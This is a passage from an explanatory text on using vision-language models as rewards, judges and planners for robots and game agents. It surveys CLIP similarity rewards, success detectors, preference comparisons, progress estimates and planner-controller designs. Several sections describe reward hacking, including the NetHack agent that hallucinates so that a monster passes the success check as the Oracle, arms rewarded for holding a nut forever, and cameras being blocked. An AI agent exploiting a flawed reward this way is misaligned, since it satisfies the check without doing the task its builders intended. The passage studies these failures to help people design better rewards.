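The simulator's appearance mattered here too. With the original colours and camera, the robot learned to kneel in 36 per cent of attempts. More realistic colours raised this to 91 per cent, and a better camera angle raised it to 100. The task stayed the same, so the reward expressed it better when the pictures looked more like the images in CLIP's training data.

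The finding that raised the most hope came from comparing four sizes of CLIP model on the kneeling task. Only the largest produced a robot that could kneel, and the other three scored zero. But when measured against human labels, the rewards improved gradually with model size, so the sudden success came when the reward became good enough to learn from. The comparison covers one task with two training runs per model, and it doesn't show at what size the next such jump would come.

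A DeepMind team reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, noted that the agent needs to know whether it has achieved the goal. A similarity of 0.3 doesn't reveal this on its own. They therefore compared the goal sentence with alternative sentences $\mathbf{g}'$ and converted the similarities into a probability:

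$$p = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{g}/\tau)}{\sum_{\mathbf{g}'}\exp(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{g}'/\tau)}, \qquad r = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p > \beta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The sum includes the goal sentence itself. A smaller $\tau$ increases the effect of small differences in similarity. $\beta$ is the threshold above which the agent gets its reward and the attempt ends.

The reward depends heavily on the choice of alternatives. Suppose a picture of the leaning nut has a similarity of 0.30 to "a nut on a peg" and 0.20 to "a nut on a table", with $\tau = 0.02$ and $\beta = 0.9$. Then $p$ is 0.99, and the arm gets the reward. If the list also contains "a nut leaning against a peg", also at 0.30, $p$ falls to just under 0.5 and the arm gets nothing. Baumli and colleagues drew their alternatives at random from the other tasks in the environment. That should help the reward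 distinguish one task from another, but it does less to prevent rewards for near misses. They suggest that a language model could write the alternatives instead, which would let a builder ask for near misses.

The researchers trained agents to find, lift and move objects in a simulated house, and to open apps on an emulated Android phone. They recorded the true reward but never gave it to the agents. The true reward rose along with CLIP's reward, though CLIP's was not perfectly accurate and a gap remained between the two. The researchers saw no reward hacking "within the training budget", but it might have appeared with longer training. Increasing the size of the CLIP model from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters again gave more accurate rewards and better agents.

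Wording also mattered on the phone tasks, where descriptive prompts such as "Screenshot of [app] on Android" produced better agents than commands such as "Open [app]". Baumli and colleagues suggest that this is because CLIP was trained on captions, which describe what is in a picture. A builder may therefore have to write a goal as a caption for CLIP's scores to reflect the intended goal.

Later work has mostly moved away from a single similarity score. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods and places the CLIP rewards among the early ones. Some newer methods track individual objects, because a similarity computed over the whole image can average away a small but decisive change. Many recent evaluators are also trained on recordings of robots, including failures and half-finished tasks.

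### Asking whether the robot succeeded

Another option is to ask a model that generates text whether the agent succeeded. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) gave a model called Flamingo eight frames of video and a question such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" The yes-or-no answer can serve as a reward of 1 or 0.

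CLIP reduces the whole sentence to one vector before comparing it with the picture. Flamingo processes the question and the frames together, so its answer can depend on whether one object is to the left of another, or on what changed between two frames. Du and colleagues also expected Flamingo's large language model to help with unfamiliar instructions. They trained Flamingo on human judgements of behaviour in a simulated house, then gave it tasks containing words absent from that training, such as arranging objects in a "square". The language model helped slightly. Flamingo reached 59 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50, while a detector designed for the house scored 50 per cent.

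Flamingo's advantage was clearer when the camera view changed. On tasks where a real robot arm inserted and removed gears, specialised detectors did better under familiar conditions, scoring 97 to 99 per cent against Flamingo's 82 to 96. When the researchers switched to a camera on the other side, some of the specialised detectors fell almost to chance, while Flamingo lost less than 10 percentage points on each task.

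Flamingo needed the training on human judgements. On everyday videos filmed from a person's point of view, it scored 50 per cent without that training and 62 per cent with it. This has since changed. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), a comparison of 13 judges on robot videos, found that models trained specially to detect robot failures did worse than all but the smallest general-purpose models.

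The model can also give a grade instead of a yes or no. *RoboReward* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 5, so an unfinished attempt can earn partial credit. A rubric can define each grade, for example by giving at most 2 when a nut touches the peg but doesn't go over it. Written guidance may help less than one would expect. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, gave a GPT-5 judge written descriptions of common failures for each task, and its agreement with human evaluators hardly improved. Adding videos of those failures helped on simple tasks, which suggests that the judge had trouble matching the descriptions to what the failures look like.

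Models that understand language better need more computation. CLIP encodes the goal sentence once and then processes pictures in large batches. Du and colleagues found that their much bigger model needed too much computation to use easily during training. Such models have since become cheaper to run. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) reports a 27-billion-parameter judge that takes 0.26 seconds per attempt on one data-centre GPU, at about $0.19 per thousand judgements, excluding video processing and the cost of running a service. At that rate, judging a million attempts would cost about $190 and take one GPU three days. Judging each of 100 steps in every attempt would cost a hundred times as much.

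Some builders therefore train a small network to imitate the judge. Whittingham's small personal project, *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback on Alignment with Human Values*, did this because GPT-4o-mini took three to six seconds per request and the agent needed about a million attempts. The small network matched GPT-4o-mini's answers 97.6 per cent of the time on recordings of an earlier agent. The new agent then trained against the small network, which made its own errors as well as those it had learned from GPT-4o-mini.

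### What the camera leaves open

A vision-language model that receives only an image has no basis for scoring two situations differently if they produce the same image, however capable the model is. For example, a nut held 1 cm above a peg looks almost the same from directly overhead as a nut on the peg, because the tip of the peg shows through the hole in both cases. An image may also not show whether a screw is tight or whether a hinge is cracked inside.

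Vision-language models have the most trouble judging contact, which matters in tasks such as putting a nut on a peg. Navasardyan and colleagues found that the models did well when success depended on which object had visibly moved. On assembly tasks that depend on parts touching or fitting together, none scored above 60 per cent, where guessing would score 50. Typical errors involve a peg that stops just short of its hole or a gripper that looks closed but isn't holding anything.

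Judges also make mistakes when the camera has captured the evidence they need. When Navasardyan and colleagues cropped the video to the area that decided the outcome, the best judge improved by about two percentage points, so some of the evidence it had missed was already in the full picture. Tian and colleagues accept that force and touch sensors would help, but point out that people judged the same robots accurately without them. A better model could fix the errors that people avoid when they watch the same video, but fixing the rest would require another camera or another kind of sensor.

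A single picture also doesn't show the order of events. If the instruction is to unplug a machine before opening its cover, a photograph of the open, unplugged machine looks the same whichever came first. Video can show the order, but judges don't always use it properly. Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators, including general-purpose models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on videos of real robots. In one group of tests, which involved a wrong object, a wrong destination or a step done out of order, most of the evaluators they compared did worse than a rule that always predicts progress. The general-purpose models noticed dropped objects fairly often but were much worse at noticing when the robot had put something in the wrong place, which looks like progress unless the judge checks the instruction.

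Evaluators can also fail to register when an agent undoes its earlier progress. In one of Liang and colleagues' recordings, a robot that was supposed to put books back on a shelf knocked the whole shelf over. Of the nine evaluators whose scores are shown for this recording, five lowered their scores when the shelf fell, and two ended up with higher scores than before.

The model also can't judge what happens outside the picture. A camera aimed at the peg won't show that the arm has pushed the other parts onto the floor. More than a third of the single-camera views in Liang and colleagues' collection gave only partial or insufficient evidence for judging the task. Extra cameras improved the results of most evaluators that could use them, though one got slightly worse.

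A person who couldn't see the peg could say so, but none of the interfaces that Liang and colleagues tested let an evaluator report that the evidence was insufficient. The agent therefore receives a reward whether or not the evaluator has enough evidence. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which describes a system that trains robots using only rewards from a video model, notes that these rewards can become noisy when the evidence is brief, hidden or ambiguous. Navasardyan and colleagues found that judges tended to report success when the evidence was ambiguous, and that having the models reason for longer didn't help. This bias adds to a robot arm's incentive to block the camera's view.

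### Harm that the instruction did not mention

Even with a perfect view, a judge model has no basis for penalizing the arm for sweeping other parts aside if its prompt covers only the nut and the peg. The model's grasp of human concepts would be much more useful if it penalized such damage without being prompted to look for it.

Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this in *Task Success is not Enough*. They collected 175 videos of household tasks in which the instruction was carried out, sometimes well and sometimes in a way that people would object to, such as handing someone scissors with the points towards them. For safety, they filmed most of the tasks being done with a hand-held grabber that looks like a robot's gripper. They then asked GPT-4V, a leading model at the time, to list any undesirable behaviour, without telling it what to look for.

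GPT-4V found 69 per cent of the problems that people had marked, but only 62 per cent of its criticisms were valid. It reported a problem in 93 per cent of the bad videos and 94 per cent of the good ones, and most of what it criticised in the good videos had not happened. A reward that subtracted a point whenever GPT-4V reported a problem would therefore have given the agent almost no information about which behaviour to avoid.

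The main problem was perception. The model could identify reasonably well what people object to, but it often couldn't tell whether a video showed it. When Guan and colleagues gave GPT-4 written descriptions of the bad videos, it correctly identified and explained the undesirable behaviour in 110 of 114 cases. This overstates its ability somewhat, because whoever wrote the descriptions had already picked out the relevant events. In another test, when people told GPT-4V which of the events it had mentioned were not in the video, the share of valid criticisms rose to 98 per cent and the false alarms on good videos almost disappeared.

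GPT-4V is an old model, and newer ones probably make fewer of these mistakes. More recently, Tian and colleagues compared three reward models with people's preferences between robot videos, which took account of safety and quality as well as success. They didn't test separately for harms the instruction leaves out. On simple pick-and-place tasks, the models agreed with people on 72 to 77 per cent of pairs. On tool-use tasks, agreement fell to between 52 and 62 per cent, where guessing gives 50. In a separate example, the robot hit a bowl while moving a lid, which the instruction had explicitly prohibited, and all three models still gave high rewards. The models can miss even a harm named in the instruction, so a builder shouldn't rely on them to catch harms it doesn't mention.

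Whittingham's project had a more encouraging result in a very simple setting. A robot on a grid had to reach a piece of fruit, often with a cat in its path. Whittingham asked GPT-4o-mini whether the robot's actions aligned with human values, without mentioning the cat. The model missed only 3 per cent of the cat's deaths, often because it mistook the bloodstain for a spill. After training on this feedback, the robot spared the cat in 97 per cent of attempts, up from 38 per cent. But the prompt mentioned human values, which a plain question about success would not. The feedback also depended on the prompt's wording. When an earlier version used the word "violate" to ask about human values, nearly all of the feedback was negative.

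Guan and colleagues got their best results from GPT-4V by showing it two videos and asking which was better. It chose the good video over the bad one 96 per cent of the time, even though it reported flaws in almost every video shown alone. When both videos were good, or both were bad, it still labelled one perfect and the other flawed.

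## Using the model's comparisons and progress estimates as a critic

GPT-4V probably did better with pairs of videos than with single ones partly because scoring requires a fixed scale. To give one picture of a nut 0.6 and another 0.7, a judge has to apply the same standard both times, and nothing keeps a model's standard steady between separate requests. A comparison only requires putting the two pictures in order, and anything that affects both equally, such as an unrealistic simulator, matters less.

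However, each comparison carries little information. It doesn't indicate whether either picture shows a finished job. A builder therefore needs hundreds or thousands of comparisons and a way to turn them into numbers that an agent can learn from.

### Turning comparisons into rewards

The usual way is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that every picture has a hidden score $r$, and that a judge prefers picture $A$ to picture $B$ with probability

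$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and each extra point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Suppose a VLM prefers a picture of a nut held over the peg to one of a nut on the table in 9 out of 10 comparisons, and prefers a nut on the peg to a nut held over it in 3 out of 4. The odds are 9 to 1 and 3 to 1, so the scores differ by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ and $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. If the nut on the table scores 0, the held nut scores 2.2 and the nut on the peg scores 3.3. Although nobody has compared the nut on the peg with the nut on the table directly, the scores predict that the nut on the peg would win with odds of 27 to 1, or 96 per cent of the time.

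In practice, a neural network called the reward model computes $r$ from the picture. Training minimises the sum of $-\log P(\text{preferred} \succ \text{other})$ over all the pairs, which makes the judge's recorded choices as probable as possible. The network can then score pictures the VLM never compared, though a policy trained against it for long enough may find pictures that the network overrates.

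The gap between two scores depends on how reliably the VLM tells the pictures apart, not on how much the difference matters for the task. The held nut gets two-thirds of the finished nut's score because the two pictures look alike. If the VLM couldn't tell them apart at all, the scores would be equal, and the arm would have no incentive to finish.

The comparisons also don't determine the zero point of the scores. Adding 5 to every score changes none of the probabilities, but it can change what the agent learns. If an attempt ends when the nut is on the peg, and every picture earns a large positive reward, the arm earns more by delaying putting the nut on the peg.

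### Comparing pictures of a robot's work

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) builds a complete training procedure on such comparisons. The system stores camera images while the robot practises. At intervals, it draws random pairs of images and asks a VLM which one achieves the goal better. The VLM first describes and compares the two images in free text, and a second request turns that text into a label. If the VLM finds no difference, the system drops the pair. The system then trains the reward model on the labels and recalculates the reward for all the stored experience, and the robot continues practising. Only the goal sentence changes from one task to the next.

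The researchers tried seven tasks. One was balancing a pole, three came from *Meta-World*, and three involved objects that are hard to describe in numbers: folding a cloth, straightening a rope, and moving a glass of water without spilling it. They allowed up to 20,000 comparisons for each *Meta-World* task but only 500 for the cloth, because Gemini-Pro did poorly on it and they had to use GPT-4V, which had a usage limit.

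Robots trained with the comparisons did better on all seven tasks than robots trained with CLIP's similarity scores. They also did better than robots trained with scores between 0 and 1 from the same VLM. On the drawer-opening task, the VLM probably gave most images a score of 0, and the reward model learned to output 0 for everything.

To estimate an upper limit on performance, Wang and colleagues also trained robots on comparisons computed from each benchmark's own reward function. Robots trained on the VLM's comparisons did about as well on every task except the cloth one, and did better at sweeping a cube into a hole. The researchers suspect this is because the hand-written reward function also rewards grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require.

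The VLM was right more often than wrong on every task, but it made more mistakes when the two images showed similar amounts of progress. This is a weakness for assembly work, where the last step changes the image least. When the researchers applied the learned reward to recordings of an expert, the reward was noisy and often fell as the expert made progress. It was highest near the end for the drawer task and for pushing a ball into a goal, but not for the cube task.

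The set-up also made the VLM's task easier. Wang and colleagues started the gripper close to the object and chose a clear camera angle. They used the simulator to make the robot invisible in the *Meta-World* images, so the arm couldn't learn to block the camera's view.

*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) describes how to train the policy directly on the VLM's comparisons. This saves the step of training a reward model, but leaves the builder without one to test.

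### A reward for playing NetHack well

NetHack is a video game in which the player explores a dungeon, fights monsters and collects objects. Between 10 and 20 per cent of its screens show a short message, such as "The door opens." In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to compare 500,000 pairs of screens from earlier games. The model received only the messages, and for each pair it picked the one that indicated better play, or neither. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, then trained an agent on the reward model's scores.

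The agent that trained only on this reward got a higher game score than one that trained on the game score itself. Training on the score taught the agent to hurry down to levels where it was too weak to survive. The language model's choices favoured killing monsters, gaining experience and exploring, which kept the agent alive for longer. Using both rewards gave the best results.

Some of the agent's behaviour was also closer to what people would do. Each player starts with a pet, and killing it raises the score. The agent trained on the score killed its pet in 99.4 per cent of games, while the one trained on Llama's choices did so in 33.4 per cent, with large differences between runs. The prompt hadn't mentioned pets. This is evidence for the human-concept advantage, but the reward didn't penalise the agent for hurting pets. Klissarov and colleagues had set the lower half of the reward model's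 scores to zero to reduce noise, and messages about hurting a kitten were among the lowest.

A sentence added to the prompt could redirect the agent. Compared with a prompt that gave no hints, one asking for gold led the agent to collect 106 per cent more gold, and one asking for combat led it to kill 150 per cent more monsters. The combat prompt also raised the reward for attacking the pet.

In the hardest task, the agent earned a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. An agent that received both this reward and the one from Llama succeeded in about 30 per cent of games, but it almost never left the first level.

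The agent had learned to wait, sometimes for thousands of turns, until it met a monster called a yellow mould. It killed the mould and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations that make monsters look like other characters. It then stayed near a monster without attacking it. If the agent survived long enough, the monster might look like the Oracle. The program that checked for success tested only whether a nearby character looked like the Oracle, so it marked the task complete.

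Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards can produce unwanted behaviour together even though each leads to acceptable behaviour when an agent trains on it alone. I think the word "composition" leaves out part of the explanation. The success check was flawed from the start, but an agent trained on the Oracle reward alone never learned the trick. Llama's choices taught the agent to survive long enough to use it. As with the flipped Lego brick, a more capable learner found a mistake that a weaker one would have missed.

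When the researchers stopped counting successes that occurred while the agent was hallucinating, it still found the Oracle, though less often. The trick also depended on the wording of the prompt given to Llama. With a reworded prompt that meant nearly the same, the agent went down the dungeon and looked for the Oracle as intended, a difference that would have been hard to predict from reading the two prompts.

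Llama's explanations show that it rated events by what they might lead to. It rated a message about a staircase and a helmet above one about solid stone, and its explanation was that a staircase offers a way further down, although the message described a staircase going up. Klissarov and colleagues note that this makes their reward resemble a value function, which an agent normally has to learn from experience. This helps the agent because it receives a reward for opening a door long before it finds anything behind it.

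A reward of this kind can also trap the agent in a loop. Llama's choices favoured finding armour and weapons, but the agent had no action for using them. In one experiment, it looped endlessly, seeking objects it couldn't use. The standard version of the method avoids this by dividing the reward for a message by the cube of the number of times it has appeared in that game, so a message earns an eighth as much the second time.

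*SENSEI* (2025), by Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, uses comparisons to encourage exploration before the agent has any task. A VLM compares pictures by how interesting they are, and a reward model learns from its choices. The agent's world model learns to predict this reward, so the agent can rate situations it has only imagined. The agent looks for interesting situations and then branches out from them to where its predictions are least certain. In both test environments, SENSEI collected more task reward while exploring than Plan2Explore, a leading method that doesn't use a VLM. "Interesting" is a vague standard, but the vagueness matters less if the agent is only gathering experience for later training than if it keeps the standard as a goal.

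### Estimating how much of the task is done

Comparisons rank situations but don't measure how much of the task the robot has completed. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) introduced Generative Value Learning (GVL), which takes 30 frames from a video and asks a VLM what percentage of the task is complete in each one. The standard for these estimates is an expert's video, in which frame $t$ of $T$ counts as $t/T$ complete.

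If a VLM sees the frames in order, it tends to give steadily rising percentages whatever the video shows, even when the robot fails. GVL therefore shuffles the frames, so that the VLM has to judge each one by its content. Only the first frame stays in place, because without it the direction of time could be unclear. For example, a video of someone putting a nut on a peg, played backwards, looks like someone taking it off. The VLM receives all the frames together and can use its earlier answers, which helps keep its estimates consistent.

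To check the estimates, Ma and colleagues put the frames in order of estimated progress and measured how well this agrees with their order in time. The measure is a rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for none and −1 for the reverse order. If the estimates for four successive frames are 10, 40, 30 and 90 per cent, the two middle frames are the wrong way round. The usual formula uses the difference $d$ between each frame's two ranks:

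$$1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6(0+1+1+0)}{4 \times 15} = 0.8$$

The researchers applied this test to 1,000 videos from 50 collections of robot recordings, using Gemini 1.5 Pro. On one large collection the average was 0.74, but it fell to −0.08 on a sample from that collection when the VLM judged each frame separately. Another 250 tasks for a two-armed robot, such as folding a dress, were much harder. The median was 0.12, rising to 0.37 when the VLM also received one worked example of the same task. Videos of people doing a task also helped.

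An expert's video is an easy test in one respect, because later frames nearly always do show more progress. It also doesn't show how the VLM would rate the strange behaviour that a robot tries during training. Ma and colleagues' test that included failures is more informative. They counted a simulated robot's attempt as successful if its correlation was above 0.5. This was right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for asking the VLM outright whether the robot had succeeded. But 29 per cent of the attempts that GVL classed as successful were failures, or 15 per cent when it was given an example.

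The estimates also helped real robots imitate human demonstrations. Training gave more weight to movements after which estimated progress rose, and less to those after which it fell. Over seven tasks with ten trials each, this method did better than plain imitation on four, the same on one and worse on two. It did worse at opening a drawer and removing gears, where the camera showed too little detail and the correlations were below 0.2. A builder can therefore measure the correlation on a few demonstrations before relying on the estimates.

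Imitation is a weak test of these estimates, though, because the robot only chooses among movements that people made. Gumbsch and colleagues later used GVL for reinforcement learning on four *Meta-World* tasks, including the one with the nut and the peg. They replaced Gemini with an open model and used the percentage it estimated for the last frame as the reward. GVL was one of only two existing VLM methods that solved any of the tasks, but it did much worse than the true reward. Other recent systems, such as RoboReward and Robo-Dopamine, train the VLM on robot videos instead of relying on a prompt.

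### Using progress as a hint

A progress estimate can serve as the reward itself or as a hint about where reward lies. Potential-based shaping uses it as a hint by adding $\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the true reward, where $\Phi$ is the judge's estimate. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this doesn't change which policies are best, whatever values $\Phi$ takes.

The three scores from the Bradley-Terry example can serve as the estimate: 0 for a nut on the table, 2.2 for a nut held over the peg and 3.3 for a nut on the peg. Suppose the true reward is 10 for putting the nut on the peg, which ends the attempt, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The arm is holding the nut and can either put it on the peg immediately or keep holding it forever.

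| What the arm does | True reward alone | With the estimate paid as reward at every step | With the change in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the nut on the peg | 10 | 13.3 | 7.8 |
| Holds the nut for ever | 0 | 22 | −2.2 |

If the arm collects 2.2 at every step, holding on earns $2.2/(1-0.9) = 22$, which is more than it gets for finishing, so the estimate has changed the goal. With shaping, each step of holding earns $0.9 \times 2.2 - 2.2 = -0.22$, or −2.2 in total. Finishing earns $10 - 2.2 = 7.8$, because the arm gives up 2.2 when it leaves the held position. Both totals are 2.2 lower than with the true reward alone, so finishing is still better by exactly 10.

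Suppose the judge scores the states backwards, giving 2.2 to the nut on the table and 0 to the held nut. The arm then loses 2.2 as soon as it picks up the nut. Starting from the table, doing the whole job brings $-2.2 + 0.9 \times 10 = 6.8$, while leaving the nut there forever brings −2.2. The job is still better by 9, as it is without the hint. But an arm that has never reached the peg has never received the 10 points, so it learns at first to leave the nut alone. A bad hint can slow training so much that the arm never finds the best policy, even though the hint doesn't change which policy is best.

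The guarantee still requires $\Phi$ to be zero at the end of the attempt, even if the judge gives the finished picture 3.3. The program must also use the same number for a situation when the arm enters it and when the arm leaves it, or the terms won't cancel. GVL's estimate for a frame can depend on the other frames in the request, so calling the VLM twice for the same situation may give two different numbers, and the arm could gain extra reward from the difference.

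### When the means become the end

Many systems use the estimate as reward anyway, sometimes without the builder realising it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how this happens when a reward model learns from choices. In its example, a woman chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that can't tell the difference will serve her more vegetables when she would have preferred a healthier ice cream.

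The standard method assumes that people choose between two stretches of behaviour by the reward within each. Marklund and colleagues assume instead that people also consider what they expect to happen afterwards. They prove that the standard method then learns the value function and treats it as the reward, provided that people choose between single steps from the same starting point and there are enough choices to link all the situations. With longer stretches, the method learns a mixture of the reward and the value function.

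Even a slight mixture can be disastrous. Their proof uses an agent that moves between three states, which could be an arm in a workshop. The arm waits an average of 100 steps for a nut to arrive, losing no points. It loses 1 point for each step it holds the nut over the peg. Putting the nut on the peg scores 100 points, and the wait begins again. An arm that puts each nut on the peg takes 102 steps per nut and scores 99 points, or 0.97 per step. An arm that holds the first nut forever scores −1 per step, the worst possible result.

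Let $V$ be the value of each state under the best policy, counted from the waiting state. Holding the nut has a value of about 97, since the 100 points are only one step away. Suppose the learned reward is

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V$$

with $\beta = 0.03$, so that it consists of 97 per cent true reward and 3 per cent value. The learned reward for holding the nut is then 1.94 per step, while doing the job averages 1.00. The arm that maximises $\hat r$ will hold the nut for ever.

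This happens in the workshop because the arm can't return to the rewarding state often but can stay indefinitely in a state that is only a means to it. The proof covers only this small example, and Marklund and colleagues expect real reward models to fit their formula only loosely. But the pattern has appeared in practice. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed at the top. Hand-written rewards have also caused this behavior. A simulated cyclist that earned points for getting closer to its destination circled it without arriving.

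Marklund and colleagues write about human choices, but their argument seems to fit language models at least as well. Llama's preference for the staircase was based on where it might lead. Wang and colleagues asked their VLM which image achieves the goal better, and when neither image shows the goal achieved, the only sensible answer is the image closer to it. The reward model therefore learns more about progress when the VLM's answers are more sensible.

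Potential-based shaping solves this only if the agent has another source of reward. If the judge's estimate is the only source, its changes add up to the same total for every policy, so training has no basis for favoring one policy over another. A builder who uses the comparisons as a hint therefore still needs a test of whether the nut is on the peg, and in a real workshop that test may be a VLM's yes-or-no answer.

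## Having the language model interpret instructions and choose tasks

At the start of a job, a language model can also turn a request into steps for a separate controller to carry out. If someone asks a robot to put the nut on the peg, the model might output "pick up the nut" and then "place the nut on the peg". The controller, which has already learned to move the robot's arm, turns each phrase into movements.

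This design puts less optimisation pressure on the language model than the earlier ones do. If the controller finished training before the user made the request, it is no longer learning to maximise reward, so it can't learn to exploit the model's interpretation of that request. But the goal's meaning can now change at two points, when the language model turns the request into steps and when the controller turns those steps into movements.

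### SayCan's rule

A language model may propose steps that the robot can't take. If someone asks for help with a spilled drink, it may recommend a vacuum cleaner that isn't in the room. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, dealt with this in an early system called SayCan. Their robot had a fixed list of skills, each with a short description $\ell$ such as "pick up the sponge". For a request $i$ and a situation $s$, SayCan chooses the skill $\pi$ with the highest value of

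$$p(\ell_\pi \mid i)\times p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)$$

The left-hand factor is the language model's probability that the skill is the right next step. The right-hand factor is the estimated probability that the skill will succeed from the robot's current state. This estimate comes from a critic, which predicts expected reward. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the expected reward equals the probability of success.

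Suppose the request is to put the nut on the peg and the gripper is empty. With invented numbers, the choice among three skills might look like this:

| Skill | Right next step? | Will it work? | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place the nut on the peg | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| Pick up the nut | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.240 |
| Pick up the screwdriver | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

The language model scores placing the nut higher than picking it up because placing matches the wording of the request, but the arm can't place a nut it isn't holding. SayCan therefore picks up the nut, adds that step to the text and recalculates the scores. Placing the nut might now get 0.85 and 0.70, for a product of 0.595. The process repeats until "done" has the highest product.

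The rule can also choose the wrong step when the model has interpreted the request correctly. Suppose the user wants the steel nut, and the model assigns 0.5 to picking it up and 0.3 to picking up a brass nut. If the steel nut is hard to reach (0.5) and the brass one is close (0.9), the products are 0.25 and 0.27, so the robot takes the brass nut. The formula doesn't account for the harm a wrong step does, so an easy wrong step can score higher than a difficult correct one.

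Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 requests in a mock kitchen. It chose a correct sequence of skills for 84 per cent of the requests and carried out 74 per cent. Without the critics, it planned 67 per cent correctly. When the researchers gave each request whole to a controller trained on short commands, the controller completed none of them.

Some successes required everyday knowledge. When a user asked for a drink and a snack after a workout, the robot brought water and an apple. But the language model caused 65 per cent of the errors, and the critics caused the other 35 per cent. The model had trouble with negation, such as a request for a snack that isn't an apple, though having it write an explanation before scoring the skills helped. On long tasks, it sometimes stopped after bringing one of two objects.

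### Robots since SayCan

Newer robots still use SayCan's division of labour. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026), many humanoid robots use one model to plan and another to produce low-level commands. The controller is usually a vision-language-action model (VLA), a VLM trained further to output movements. It accepts any phrase, so the planner no longer has to choose from a fixed list. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a controller that moves a humanoid's whole body, whereas its predecessors moved only the upper half.

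*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes how a planner and a controller would pack a suitcase for London. The planner, called the orchestrator, looks up the weather forecast and tells the controller to pack the rain jacket. The controller splits this instruction into movements of a few seconds each, and the orchestrator decides when to move on to the next item.

The researchers tried two orchestrators with the same controller on eight long tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, the failure rate was 44.5 per cent. Wrong plans or instructions accounted for 25.5 points of this, the controller for 13, and ending a step too early or too late for 6. With a model trained to reason about physical scenes, the failure rate was 22 per cent, with 9 points from plans or instructions, 9 from the controller and 4 from mistimed endings. The controller may have failed less often because clearer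 instructions were easier to carry out, though with eight tasks the difference could be chance.

Planning has improved since then. In *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark for long robot tasks, the best models broke a request into the right steps 93.1 per cent of the time. They were worse at tracking what had already happened. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 2 recognised only about 54 per cent of completed steps, but seldom mistook an unfinished step for a finished one. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that ER 2 places a video frame in the right one of five progress bands 57.4 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

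*PLanAR* (2026) describes a planner that sometimes reported that an object was not in the gripper after the robot had picked it up. Placing three objects takes six checks, and if each check were right 95 per cent of the time, all six would be right only 74 per cent of the time. Often the robot only repeats a step unnecessarily, but a robot that should add one spoonful of salt will add a second if it doesn't register the first.

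A planner is usually worth having. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) found that using a naive planner, with no memory and no time to reason, often worked better than sending the request directly to the same controller.

### Conditions that never reach the controller

The equations in *τ0-VLA* (2026) show how a planner can keep part of a user's request from reaching the controller. Without a planner, the controller's command $c_t$ at step $t$ is the full request, $c_t = \ell$. With a planner, the command is the planner's current step, $c_t = z_t$. The controller acts only on $z_t$ and what it senses, so it has no access to any part of the request that $z_t$ leaves out.

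Suppose the user asks the arm to put the nut on the peg without touching the glass gauge beside it. A planner might output the same two correct steps as before. The controller can then knock the gauge over while placing the nut, and each step will still pass its check. The planner may have interpreted the condition correctly but left it out of the steps.

Published failure counts don't show how often this happens. SayCan's tendency to bring only one object when asked for two is a similar failure, since the plan left out half of the request. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* counts wrong plans and wrong instructions together, so its 9 per cent may or may not include cases where an otherwise sound plan left out a condition.

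The planner could repeat the condition in every step, but this works only if the controller has learned what "without touching the gauge" requires. The planner could also monitor the condition itself and interrupt the controller when needed. Hansen and Xu report that their planner halts a humanoid robot when a person comes near and resumes once the area is clear. They also announce a benchmark that tests whether a planner enforces safety constraints while it directs a controller. Halting works when a person walks into view, but an arm can tip over a gauge before the planner processes the next frame.

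Other kinds of message between planner and controller also have weaknesses. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, describes written steps as flexible but possibly ambiguous, code as precise but brittle, and pictures of the goal as rich but resource-intensive to generate. A picture of the finished job would also leave the arm free to move the gauge and put it back.

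### Controllers that learned something else from the words

A complete instruction doesn't help if the controller doesn't use it. *LangForce* (2026) tested this by training a controller on camera images alone. On 24 simulated tasks, this controller succeeded 44.6 per cent of the time, compared with 47.8 per cent for one that also received instructions. The test scenes were so similar to the training scenes that an image was nearly enough to determine what to do.

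*APT* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why training leads to this. Let $v$ be the image, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action, and let $H$ measure uncertainty in bits. Then

$$H(a\mid v) - H(a\mid v,\ell)\;\le\; H(\ell\mid v)$$

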